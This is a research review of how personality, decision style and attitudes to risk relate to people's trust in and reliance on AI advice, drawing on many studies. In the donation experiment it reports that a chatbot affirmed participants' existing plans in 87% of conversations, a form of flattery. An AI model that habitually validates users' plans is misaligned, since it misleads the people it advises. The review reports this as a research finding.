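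An experiment by Merritt and Ilgen (2008) supports the idea that propensity to trust matters most early on. According to Gallimore and colleagues' summary, dispositional trust and extraversion were associated with trust in automation, particularly early in the interaction, before people had much basis for judging the system. This may explain why propensity did not distinguish the three types of people Chung and Yang identified from changes in trust over many trials.

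### Stated trust in a new AI system

*First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara, 2023) studied people who knew almost nothing about a system. The researchers showed 127 people a two-minute video in which a fictional banking assistant introduced itself. Participants answered three questions about their tendency to trust before the video, and rated their trust in the assistant on a five-point scale after it. The researchers then compared the 36 people who trusted the assistant with the 62 who did not, leaving out the 29 whose trust was exactly in the middle.

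Propensity to trust machines was clearly higher in the high-trust group (effect size r = 0.38). In about 76% of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who trusted the assistant had the higher propensity, counting ties as half. Neuroticism and openness to experience, two broad personality traits, did not differ reliably between the groups.

Among people who trusted the assistant, 46% described it using words to do with usefulness and 6% used words to do with danger. Among those who didn't trust it, the figures were 15% and 30%. Half the participants had seen an assistant that acted only on request, and the other half had seen one that moved money without asking, but this made no measurable difference to trust (r = 0.03).

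The 0.38 figure could be too high or too low. Leaving out the people in the middle exaggerates how much people in general differ. The trust and propensity questions were also in the same questionnaire, so similar wording may have produced some of the agreement between them.

However, people did not answer the three propensity questions very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, was 0.50, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Poor measurement can make real relationships look weaker. With a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.35, even if the researchers measured the other quantity perfectly.

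In *Trust in AI Revisited*, Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026) asked 97 employees of a large Swiss bank about ChatGPT, repeating an earlier survey of 105 students. They analysed the answers with a path model, which estimates how several measurements might influence one another in a chain. Each link has a coefficient, β, which is the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other predictors stay the same.

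The direct link from propensity to trust in ChatGPT was 0.34, compared with 0.26 among the students. But people with a higher propensity also thought better of ChatGPT's performance (0.56), found it easier to understand (0.33) and thought better of its developers' intentions (0.35), and these opinions had their own links to trust. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives the total:

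0.34 + (0.56 × 0.22) + (0.33 × 0.01) + (0.35 × 0.30) = 0.57

This is a strong relationship for a personality measure, but propensity is much more weakly related to the intention to use ChatGPT. The link from trust to intention was 0.40, so the model implies a correlation of 0.57 × 0.40 = 0.23 between propensity and intention, or about 5% of the variance. The relationship with actual use may be weaker still, because people do not always do what they intend.

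Perceived performance predicted trust among the students but not reliably among the bank employees. Karg and colleagues suggest that the employees, who could not freely use ChatGPT at work, had less experience of how well it performs and relied instead on their general disposition. This would fit the idea that propensity matters most at the start. But the 95% confidence interval for the employees' coefficient ran from −0.03 to 0.48, which includes the students' value of 0.38, so the two groups may not differ. The model also fitted the data imperfectly, and a single survey cannot show which opinion came first. People who like ChatGPT may answer questions about machines in general more favourably because of it.

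The bank survey and the video study both use one set of questionnaire answers to predict another. A person who gives generous ratings to everything would score high on both sets and might still ignore the AI's advice.

### When trust and behaviour differ

*The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Those with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the assistant but did not show more trust in their behaviour. Explanations from the assistant also raised reported trust but not behavioural trust. With 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between propensity to trust and behaviour. Gallimore and colleagues cite other research in which a general propensity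 to trust was associated with both beliefs and behaviour, even after accounting for standard personality measures.

Two papers from November 2026 compared how people viewed chatbots with how they acted. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. The 572 participants included those who gave the advice.

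People trusted the chatbot much more than human advisers, rating its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, against 4.4 for the humans, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found its advice more convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

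Participants' trust in their adviser could have little effect on their donations because of the advice they received. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The chatbot also affirmed what the participant was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Someone who plans to give £20 and hears that this is a thoughtful choice has no reason to change it, however much they trust the adviser. When the researchers asked the chatbot directly how it would divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to the charity all 20 times. If it had argued for that in the conversations, participants who trusted it more might have donated more.

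The experiment compared two kinds of adviser, so its main result does not show whether the more trusting people within each group took more notice of the advice. The only evidence on this is the correlation between trustworthiness ratings and how much people said the advice had changed their minds, which was 0.17 for those who talked to the chatbot and 0.42 for those with a human adviser. The difference between these correlations was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they had made.

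In the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, Jones and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which people relied on the assistants about equally despite rating their accuracy differently. In the second experiment, 128 students talked to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer current, and received no feedback. On the final question, they adopted the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had been right all four times before, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong every time. Afterwards, they rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the accurate assistant an average of 3.0 and the inaccurate one 4.0.

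Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have vaguely sensed that the assistant was unreliable, but not strongly enough to change their decisions. Or they may have formed their opinion afterwards by remembering how often they had disagreed with it.

Students' opinions of the assistants matched their behaviour more closely when they received feedback. In the first experiment, where students saw the right answers, they rated the reliability of the accurate assistant at 4.1 and the inaccurate one at 2.5. They adopted the accurate assistant's final answer 95% of the time and the inaccurate one's 61% of the time.

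### Asking for advice and following it

Most experiments show the advice to every participant, but *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) made it optional. In the first study, from early 2024, 200 Americans each planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They could press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI.

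Participants asked for the AI's plan for 81% of the events. When a participant's confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, the odds of asking were about five times as high. For someone who would otherwise ask half the time, this would raise the chance to about 84%. Participants' confidence in their own planning had an almost equally large effect in the opposite direction.

The researchers measured reliance by how similar the text of each person's plan was to the AI's, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (complete similarity). Among people who had asked for the AI's plan, those whose confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.02 higher on average. Confidence before the task therefore predicted both decisions, but it was a much stronger predictor of whether people asked for the AI's plan than of how closely they followed it.

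At the end of the study, participants also answered broader questions, such as how accurate and helpful they thought generative AI was and how comfortable they would feel relying on it for important tasks. People with more favourable beliefs had generally asked for advice more often, but none of these beliefs reliably predicted how closely they followed it. When the researchers analysed all the beliefs together, asking was most clearly connected with the belief that the AI had been helpful in this experiment. People who never asked for advice had little reason to believe this, so the belief looks more like a result of asking than a cause.

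The pattern was the opposite for everyday use of generative AI. Frequent users followed the advice slightly more closely (r = 0.16) but were not reliably more likely to ask for it (r = 0.06).

### A closer link in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that trust and reliance were much more closely related. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as people spent building it. For each claim, an AI system predicted whether it was true and gave its degree of certainty. Participants could open two documents the system had used, and then chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Half the predictions were wrong, and participants used 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones.

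After the eight claims, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Their answers had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they had used its predictions, meaning the two measures shared 18% of their variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 64% of pairs of people, the more trusting person would also have used the predictions more often.

Other figures in the paper conflict with this result. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups that saw different explanations from the AI, and they report a negative correlation between trust and agreement in every group, between −0.17 and −0.35. Three negative correlations can combine into a clearly positive one only if the groups differ greatly, for example if one group trusted the AI and agreed with it far more than the others did. But these groups were similar: they used 52%, 58% and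 54% of the predictions, and their trust did not differ reliably.

Some of the figures are therefore probably mislabelled. The three negative correlations may belong to the comparison between trust and the use of evidence, because their average of −0.29 matches the overall correlation the paper gives for that comparison. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) again gives the overall result as 0.425, which is probably right but needs replication.

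### Why the results differ

Whether people could choose to consult the AI probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose 50 people trust AI and 50 don't. Of the trusting people, 45 ask for its advice, while only 15 of the others do. Those 15 have decided that the AI is worth asking on this occasion, so they may be just as ready as the trusting people to follow what it recommends:

| | Ask for advice | Follow it after asking | Follow it overall |
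|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trusting people | 45 | 36 of 45 (80%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| 50 distrustful people | 15 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The trusting group follows AI advice three times as often as the other group, but a researcher who looked only at people who had asked for advice would conclude that trust is unrelated to reliance. When everyone sees the advice, as in the fact-checking study, the comparison also includes people who would never have asked for it.

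The second study by Colombatto and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. The researchers decided at random which of 300 people would receive advice. Only 25% of the plans people wrote after receiving it were more than 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 53% when people had asked for advice. The comparison is rough because the AI's plans in the second study also left out more steps.

Optional advice can't be the whole explanation, since the donation experiment and the experiments on wrong assistants gave everyone in their advice groups an adviser. Another difference is that those experiments tested whether a change of adviser altered both trust and behaviour, whereas Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study tested whether more trusting people relied more on the same system. The two results can differ. If everyone trusts a chatbot more than a person but the two give identical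 advice, average behaviour will not change, even if the most trusting people follow both advisers more closely.

The choice that Warren and colleagues offered was also unusually close to a direct question about trust. In early trials, they asked whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To draw attention to the AI, the researchers changed the options to using its prediction or doing more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* interprets the trust questionnaire in this study as essentially a measure of "subjective reliance", or how far people feel they rely on the AI, so it is not surprising that people who said they relied on the system had more often chosen to use it. A question about machines in general is much further from any particular decision. Eight decisions are also a more reliable measure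 of a person's behaviour than the single donation in the lottery experiment.

Participants in the fact-checking study rated their trust after making all their decisions, so those decisions may have partly shaped their trust. Seeing advice from an AI can also raise people's opinion of it. In the second study by Colombatto and colleagues, people randomly assigned to receive advice ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than people who received none, after adjusting for their earlier confidence. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to measure people's general tendency to trust machines beforehand, make the advice optional for a random half of the participants, and record many decisions from each person.

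### Trusting more and checking less

A link between trust and agreement does not show that trusting people use AI well. In the fact-checking study, people with more trust were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the documents (r = −0.29) and more likely to say they had used the AI's explanations (r = 0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Relying on the explanations rather than the documents resembles the complacency that Merritt and colleagues tried to measure, although it concerns which information people used, not how often they monitored a machine.

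To test more directly whether people check the AI's plans, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed an important step from each one. In the first study, people who asked for the AI's plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for people who worked alone. The second study used random assignment, which largely rules out the possibility that the people who worked alone were simply better planners. This time the researchers removed three steps from each plan, and people who received the AI's plan included 18% of them, compared with 25% for people without it.

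People's earlier confidence in the AI did not predict whether they supplied the missing steps in either study. In the second study, people who were more confident in their own planning supplied more of the missing steps.

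## Personality traits and decision-making styles

Personality questionnaires cover life in general, such as whether someone worries a lot or enjoys hard puzzles, whereas propensity questionnaires are directly about machines. If people's answers to personality questionnaires predicted whether they accept advice from AI, those answers would help explain why some people trust machines more than others do.

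### The Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. *Openness* is curiosity and a taste for new experiences, which might make people more willing to try new technology. *Agreeableness* is warmth and a willingness to cooperate, and agreeable people may extend their trust in others to machines. *Extraversion* means being sociable and energetic, so extraverts may enjoy a system they can talk to. People high in *neuroticism* are prone to worry and may expect a machine to fail. People high in *conscientiousness* tend to be organised and careful, and may value a dependable system but distrust an erratic one.

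By the end of 2021, researchers had published at least 58 papers on personality and trust in AI systems, including robots, automated vehicles and chatbots. Eighteen of these papers measured all five traits, and another 11 measured just one of them. They reported these links with trust:

| Trait | Papers that tested it (approximate) | High scorers trusted AI more | High scorers trusted AI less |
|---|---|---|---|
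| Agreeableness | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Openness | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Extraversion | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 0 | 3 |

For every trait except conscientiousness, nearly all the reported links point the same way. But most tests found no link. Even for agreeableness, fewer than half the papers reported one, and for neuroticism only about one in seven did.

A count like this gives weak and strong results the same weight, whereas a meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan et al., 2023) combined data from 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. It found that characteristics of the person, the AI system and the situation all predicted trust. According to *Trusting the Machine* (Karg, Jäger and Asprion, 2025), the meta-analysis found more trust among people high in openness and less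 among people high in neuroticism. This agrees with the count, but it concerns trust, not reliance.

Karg and colleagues also surveyed 114 business information technology students at a Swiss university. The students answered three questions about each of the Big Five traits and three about their general tendency to trust AI. Those higher in neuroticism (β = −0.29) or conscientiousness (β = −0.26) trusted AI less. The other three traits had no reliable relation to trust.

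Together the five traits explained 15.2% of the variance, which is a lot for such a short questionnaire. Five unrelated measures would explain about 5% by chance in a sample of this size, and the standard correction for this lowers the figure to 10.5%. The analysis also covered only 97 of the students, partly because the researchers dropped eight whose answers had an unusually strong influence on the result. Dropping such people can make the traits seem to explain more than they would in a new group of students.

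The result for conscientiousness conflicts with some earlier work. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which conscientious people had more trust in a system that made suggestions both on request and unprompted. Karg and colleagues suggest that conscientious people value reliability and may not find it in current AI systems. If so, the same trait could increase trust in a dependable system and reduce trust in a chatbot that makes things up. But Karg and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the survey did not ask about any particular system.

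Results for agreeableness, the trait with the most support in the table, also differ when researchers measure use instead of trust. Mei and colleagues cite a study of students in India and Thailand in which agreeable students used ChatGPT less, while those high in openness used it more, as one would expect.

### Locus of control

Locus of control is the extent to which people think they control what happens to them. After failing an exam, someone with an *internal* locus of control tends to blame their own preparation, while someone with an *external* one is more likely to blame bad luck or an unfair examiner. People who feel in control might prefer to make their own decisions, and those who don't might be more willing to take advice.

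Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, tested this idea with a card game. Players saw four numbers between 0 and 9 and guessed whether a hidden fifth number was higher or lower than the fourth. Of the 171 players, 113 received a suggestion in each of ten rounds. The researchers told half of these players that the suggestions came from earlier participants and the other half that they came from an AI algorithm. In fact, both the suggestions and the feedback on whether each guess was correct were random.

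Players with a more internal locus of control followed slightly fewer suggestions, whether they thought the advice came from people or from AI. The correlation was −0.17, so locus of control accounted for 2.9% of the variance. This result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.083), though Sharan and Romano treat it as evidence that locus of control predicts behaviour. With 113 people, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.34 to +0.02.

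Players in this game may also have differed too little in their tendency to follow suggestions for personality to predict it. They followed 4.8 of the ten suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of 1.36. If they had ignored the suggestions completely, they would still have matched about five by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.58. There is therefore no sign that some players were more inclined to follow the suggestions than others.

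None of the Big Five traits predicted how many suggestions players followed. Neuroticism on its own had no reliable correlation with how much players said they trusted the suggestions. It predicted lower trust (β = −0.25) only when the researchers analysed all the traits and locus of control together, and that analysis as a whole was not statistically significant. This is still one of the three papers in the table that link neuroticism to lower trust.

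Seven of the 58 papers measured locus of control. Two of them, including this one, reported that people with an internal locus of control trusted AI less.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People who enjoy thinking should be more willing to check a recommendation, so they should accept fewer wrong ones. They might also ask for less help.

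In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), Pitts, Rani and colleagues gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Eight suggestions were right and six contained deliberate errors. Students with a higher need for cognition did better on a combined measure of following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones (r = 0.37). They were less likely to reject good advice (r = −0.31), but not significantly less likely to follow bad advice, even though need for cognition should help most with avoiding that mistake.

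The study's questionnaire was about enjoying *programming* problems, so it may partly have measured skill. Students' knowledge of programming had almost the same correlation with using the suggestions well (0.37) and a stronger one with rejecting good advice (−0.44). A student who understands loops can recognise a correct loop whether or not they enjoy thinking. The sample was also small, so the true correlation with good use could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.59.

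Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no such benefit in a larger experiment. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications, most of them with help from an AI system. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ reliably in accuracy or mental effort.

Earlier results were also mixed. Cau and Spano describe a 2021 experiment on nutrition in which people with a high need for cognition generally performed better, and a 2023 experiment with mazes in which need for cognition made no detectable difference to overreliance. In a 2019 study of music recommendations, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. In a follow-up, the same group found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived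 the explanations.

The design of the two music studies may explain the difference. In the first, people had to open the explanations themselves, while in the second the explanations were always visible. How much people enjoy thinking may matter more when the extra thinking is optional. Cau and Spano also suggest that differences fade as tasks become more complex.

In Jones and colleagues' 2026 experiments on consistently wrong assistants, people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion. This resistance helps when the adviser is wrong, but it is underreliance when the adviser is right. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) examined whether people used AI for a task at all. Need for cognition did not predict this (β = −0.07, p = 0.50), but people with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more (β = 0.26).

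Actively open-minded thinking, a related trait, is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people stop and think while using AI for writing. Contrary to what researchers would expect, participants who scored higher on this trait were worse at telling faulty AI responses from sound ones. Each extra unit on the scale lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 28%. Open-minded people may have given the AI too much benefit of the doubt, but this is a guess.

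### Why the findings disagree

Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and reliance is 0.1. A study of 113 people, the number who received suggestions in the card game, would have an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. To be significant, the correlation in that study would have to be at least 0.19, nearly twice the true value. About one in six studies of 100 people would find a correlation in the wrong direction. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small.

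Researchers also tend to test many relationships at once. Sharan and Romano tested six personality measures against three outcomes, and Pitts and colleagues tested six measures taken before the task against three kinds of reliance. Each paper therefore contains at least 18 tests, enough for about one to appear significant by chance.

Chance is less likely to explain all of the findings on conscientiousness. If the trait were unrelated to trust and each of the 18 papers had run a single test, only about one would have reported a link. Five did, but the links were not all in the same direction. Papers that ran several tests were more likely to report a false link, but the trait may also have different effects with different systems. To test that possibility, researchers would have to give the same people both a reliable system and an unreliable one.

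The studies also differ in whether they measured attitudes or behaviour. The Big Five explained about a tenth of the variance in the Swiss students' answers about AI, but did not predict what players did in the card game. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Still, as in the surveys of propensity to trust, people high in neuroticism could report less trust because they tend to answer questions negatively, without being any less likely to follow advice. Even propensity to trust, which is more closely related to accepting AI recommendations, did not predict reliance in two studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

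A trait may predict reliance on AI only because it is correlated with something else, such as age or knowledge of the subject. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) randomly varied the personality that an AI system displayed, but it could only measure, not assign, the personalities of the system's users.

### Leaving decisions to others

Mei and colleagues avoided several of these problems by recording the behaviour of 810 people. They also measured how people usually approach decisions, which is closer to taking advice than the Big Five traits are. *Vigilant* people gather information carefully before they decide. *Hypervigilant* people decide in a hurried, anxious way. People high in *buckpassing* leave decisions to others and agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me".

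The researchers regard these styles as ways of coping with the stress of a decision, and a person's style can change with the situation. The styles are therefore less fixed than personality traits, although the questionnaire asks how people usually behave.

The participants were volunteers aged 12 to 90 from 69 countries, who took part online between August 2023 and April 2024. Each judged whether ten claims about food, such as that pregnant women should eat for two, were facts or myths. They could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's decision, after which they could also open a short explanation. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, mostly from ChatGPT's output in July 2023, and made sure each person's set contained six right answers and four wrong ones.

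On average, participants looked at the AI's decision for 30% of the claims. People who scored more than one standard deviation above the mean for buckpassing looked 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those more than one standard deviation below it. Scoring one point higher on the 12-point scale would raise a person's rate of looking from 30% to about 31%. Vigilance and hypervigilance made no reliable difference.

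Buckpassers also spent less time on the explanations they opened. People took 14 seconds on average to answer after opening one. This time fell by 0.4 seconds for each extra point of buckpassing and rose by 0.5 seconds for each extra point of vigilance. At the end, 20% of those high in buckpassing said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of those low in it.

The link between buckpassing and looking at the AI's decision weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) when the researchers accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI's accuracy. Younger people tended to score higher on buckpassing and looked at the AI's decisions more often, so part of the original link may come from age.

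Participants did not always accept the AI's decision after looking at it. They gave the same answer as the AI 83% of the time when they looked, though they also matched it 67% of the time when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, participants were right on 23% of claims if they looked and 57% if they didn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. People probably looked more often when they were unsure, so the AI's advice may not explain all of these differences.

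Even if it did, looking 8 percentage points more often would have lowered a person's overall accuracy by less than one point. Participants high in buckpassing were right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for those low in it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mei and colleagues argue that a small tendency to look could matter more for people who use AI often, particularly if the AI performs badly.

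### What the 0.6% and the 47% mean

The three decision-making styles together explained 0.6% of the variance in whether people looked at the AI's decision, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1. This is compatible with the gap between 25% and 33%, because that gap compares people from opposite ends of the scale, and most people are in the middle.

The full model explained 47%. It contained the same three styles, plus a separate baseline for each participant and each food claim. If Nina looks at the AI's decision for nine claims out of ten and Paul looks for only one, the model can account for the difference by giving Nina a high baseline and Paul a low one, whatever the reason for it. It can also give a high baseline to a claim that puzzles nearly everyone.

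Some of the gap between 0.6% and 47% comes from differences between the claims, so it cannot all be attributed to personality. The total does not show how much comes from each. A designer also could not use the 47% to predict what a new user will do, because the model estimates a person's baseline from that person's own decisions.

Differences between people must account for a good part of the variation in how often they looked at the AI's decisions. If everyone had the same 30% chance of looking at each claim, luck alone would give their individual rates a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, but the actual figure was 26. The three styles explained very little of these differences between people.

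Adding age, education, and knowledge and opinion of AI to decision-making styles raised the variance explained to only 3.3%. The rest could reflect other traits, previous experience with ChatGPT, or how rushed or tired people were when they took part. These temporary states can't be distinguished from a lasting preference for asking on the basis of a single session of about nine minutes.

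## Attitudes to risk and uncertainty

People who hand a decision to an AI system may want to avoid responsibility, but they may also dislike not knowing how things will turn out. Researchers divide this dislike into several attitudes, which are easy to confuse because people call them all caution.

### Four attitudes and how researchers measure them

| Attitude | What the person dislikes | A typical measure |
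|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Variable outcomes, even when the odds are known | A choice between a sure £40 and a coin toss for £100 |
| Ambiguity aversion | Not knowing the odds | A choice between betting on a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls and betting on a bag with an unknown mixture |
| Loss aversion | Losing a sum, more than they would like gaining it | The smallest prize that would persuade them to risk £10 on a coin toss |
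| Intolerance of uncertainty | Being uncertain at all | A questionnaire with statements such as "Unforeseen events upset me greatly" |

Someone who takes a sure £40 over a coin toss that pays £50 on average is risk-averse. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, players bet on a colour drawn from one of two bags, one with known odds and one with an unknown mixture. They may bet on either colour, so the unknown mixture gives them no worse a chance, but many people still prefer the bag with known odds. Someone who demands a prize of £20 to risk losing £10 on a coin toss gives losses twice the weight of gains. This is about average. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 607 estimates in which the mean weight was between 1.8 and 2.1.

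Intolerance of uncertainty differs from willingness to gamble because it concerns distress at not knowing, and its questionnaire involves no bets. A poker player may happily gamble on known odds and still lie awake waiting for a medical test result.

People's answers to questionnaires about risk often do not match the choices they make. In 2017, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Scores on the questionnaires were fairly closely related to one another but had little relation to what the same people did in tasks with money at stake. Results from different tasks were also only weakly related to each other. A study that finds no link between "risk attitude" and the use of AI might therefore have found one with a different measure.

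In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people forecasting world events which kind of advice they preferred. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

### Why caution can favour either choice

Elena and Jack are equally cautious drivers, and their navigation app suggests an unfamiliar short cut. Elena stays on the main road because she has driven it for years, while Jack follows the app because he is lost. Each has chosen the option that seems safer, and a test of risk aversion would not have told them apart.

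Ambiguity aversion could likewise make people either less or more likely to accept AI advice. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) expected it to make people favour their own judgement, because people are more familiar with the uncertainty in their own judgement than with the uncertainty in an AI system's. But if a hospital publishes the error rate of its diagnostic system, a newly qualified doctor may know how often the system is wrong better than she knows how often she is. Ambiguity aversion would then lead her to accept the system's advice.

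This may be one reason risk aversion did not reliably predict whether players in Fenneman and colleagues' investment game preferred algorithms or humans. Predicting what cautious people will do also requires knowing which option they think is safer.

### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

People can also be cautious with money and adventurous about accuracy. Imagine a model whose forecasts are always off by 4, and a human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The model's average error is 4 and the human's is 5. Which one a person prefers depends on how quickly their displeasure grows with the size of the error:

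| Displeasure grows with | Model | Human forecaster | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error itself | 4 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 | Model |
| The square of the error | 16 | (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 | Model |
| The square root of the error | 2.00 | (0 + 3.16) / 2 = 1.58 | Human |

The square root is an example of diminishing sensitivity to error, in which each extra unit of error matters less than the one before. Other formulas also favour the human. If displeasure is the error raised to a power p, the human is preferred whenever p is below about 0.76.

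In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found across nine studies with 4,820 participants that people reacted less to each further unit of error. People also preferred forecasting methods whose performance varied more, all else being equal.

In several experiments described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or nearly perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be badly wrong. In another experiment, where participants could pay for an upgrade, they spent more on a model with a higher chance of perfect forecasts than on others with the same average performance and expected earnings. A dislike of machines cannot explain these results, because the participants were choosing between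 models.

Other participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The researchers varied how unpredictable the task was. When it was more unpredictable, perfect forecasts were rarer, even for the algorithm, and participants were more likely to use their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they were more likely than the algorithm to make a perfect forecast.

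Diminishing sensitivity also makes an algorithm's advantage feel smaller when errors are large. In a predictable task, the algorithm might be exactly right while a person is off by 2. In an unpredictable one, the algorithm might be off by 10 and the person by 12. The gap is 2 in both tasks, but if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the difference in displeasure is 1.41 in the first and only 0.30 in the second. People may therefore reject good algorithms most readily in fields such as investing and medicine, where even the best forecasts are often wrong.

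Participants in the 2020 studies chose among statistical forecasts, before most people had used a chatbot, but the tendency has held up in more recent work on predictions. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies in which people cared more about being right than about their average error. This preference influenced their decisions even when money was at stake.

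Dietvorst gives the example of a machine that produces random whole numbers from 0 to 5. High numbers are more common, so the average is 3.2 and the most frequent number is 5. A statistical model that minimises squared error would predict 3.2, which the machine can never produce. Participants in his studies tended to predict the most likely outcome, here 5, and to avoid impossible values. They also preferred models built to treat each extra unit of error as less important than the one before. An AI system that minimises squared error may therefore give people a forecast they don't want, even if it has learned everything correctly.

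He suggests several causes. People may find it hard to feel the difference between being off by 20 and off by 22, or may remember past forecasts only as right, almost right or wrong. Some may care mainly about beating other forecasters, which usually requires a nearly perfect answer. These causes could well be stronger in some people than in others, but the studies were designed to establish what people typically do. To find out whether the tendency predicts who accepts AI advice, researchers would have to estimate each person's p in one task and compare it with their choices in another.

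### Losses and betrayal

Bizer and colleagues tested whether the threat of a loss would make people use a better algorithm. In spring 2024, they had 200 German students do a tedious coding task for pay. Half received €5 in cash and then faced an investment decision in which they could lose €3 of it. The other half received €2 and could gain €3. Everyone chose whether a human expert or an algorithm would make the decision:

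| | Human expert | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with €5 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of ending with €2 | 40% | 30% |
| Average payment | €3.80 | €4.10 |
| Chosen by students who could lose €3 | 23% | 77% |
| Chosen by students who could gain €3 | 9% | 91% |

The threat of a loss reduced use of the algorithm, although the researchers had expected it to increase use. With 100 students in each group, the true difference could be from about 4 to 24 percentage points.

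Loss aversion in the usual sense can't explain why anyone chose the human expert. Both choices led to either €2 or €5, and the algorithm gave the better chance of €5, so students who were more averse to losing €3 had more reason to choose the algorithm. The students who chose the expert may have doubted the stated odds, or wanted a person to be responsible. Bizer and colleagues think the loss made the decision seem more serious. They cite *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz and colleagues, 2023), which found more algorithm aversion when the consequences were more serious.

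The results conflict with a 2023 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's. Bizer and colleagues did not report how loss-averse each student was, so their experiment shows that describing a decision as a possible loss can change what a group does, but not whether loss-averse people use algorithms less than others.

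*Betrayal aversion* is a dislike of having one's trust broken, on top of the dislike of the loss itself. For example, a saver might accept a 5% chance that the market wipes out an investment but refuse a 5% chance that an adviser steals it. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which the risk of betrayal was the same whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to let the human adviser decide, which reduced their earnings by 20%. It had no such effect with the algorithm.

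One kind of caution therefore led people away from algorithms, while another led them away from human advisers. The experiments involved different risks. The expert in Bizer and colleagues' experiment could make a mistake but could not cheat anyone, so the students had no reason to fear betrayal. People may be more willing to accept an AI recommendation when their main worry about a human adviser is dishonesty, for example because the adviser earns a commission.

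### Advice that matches a person's taste for exploring

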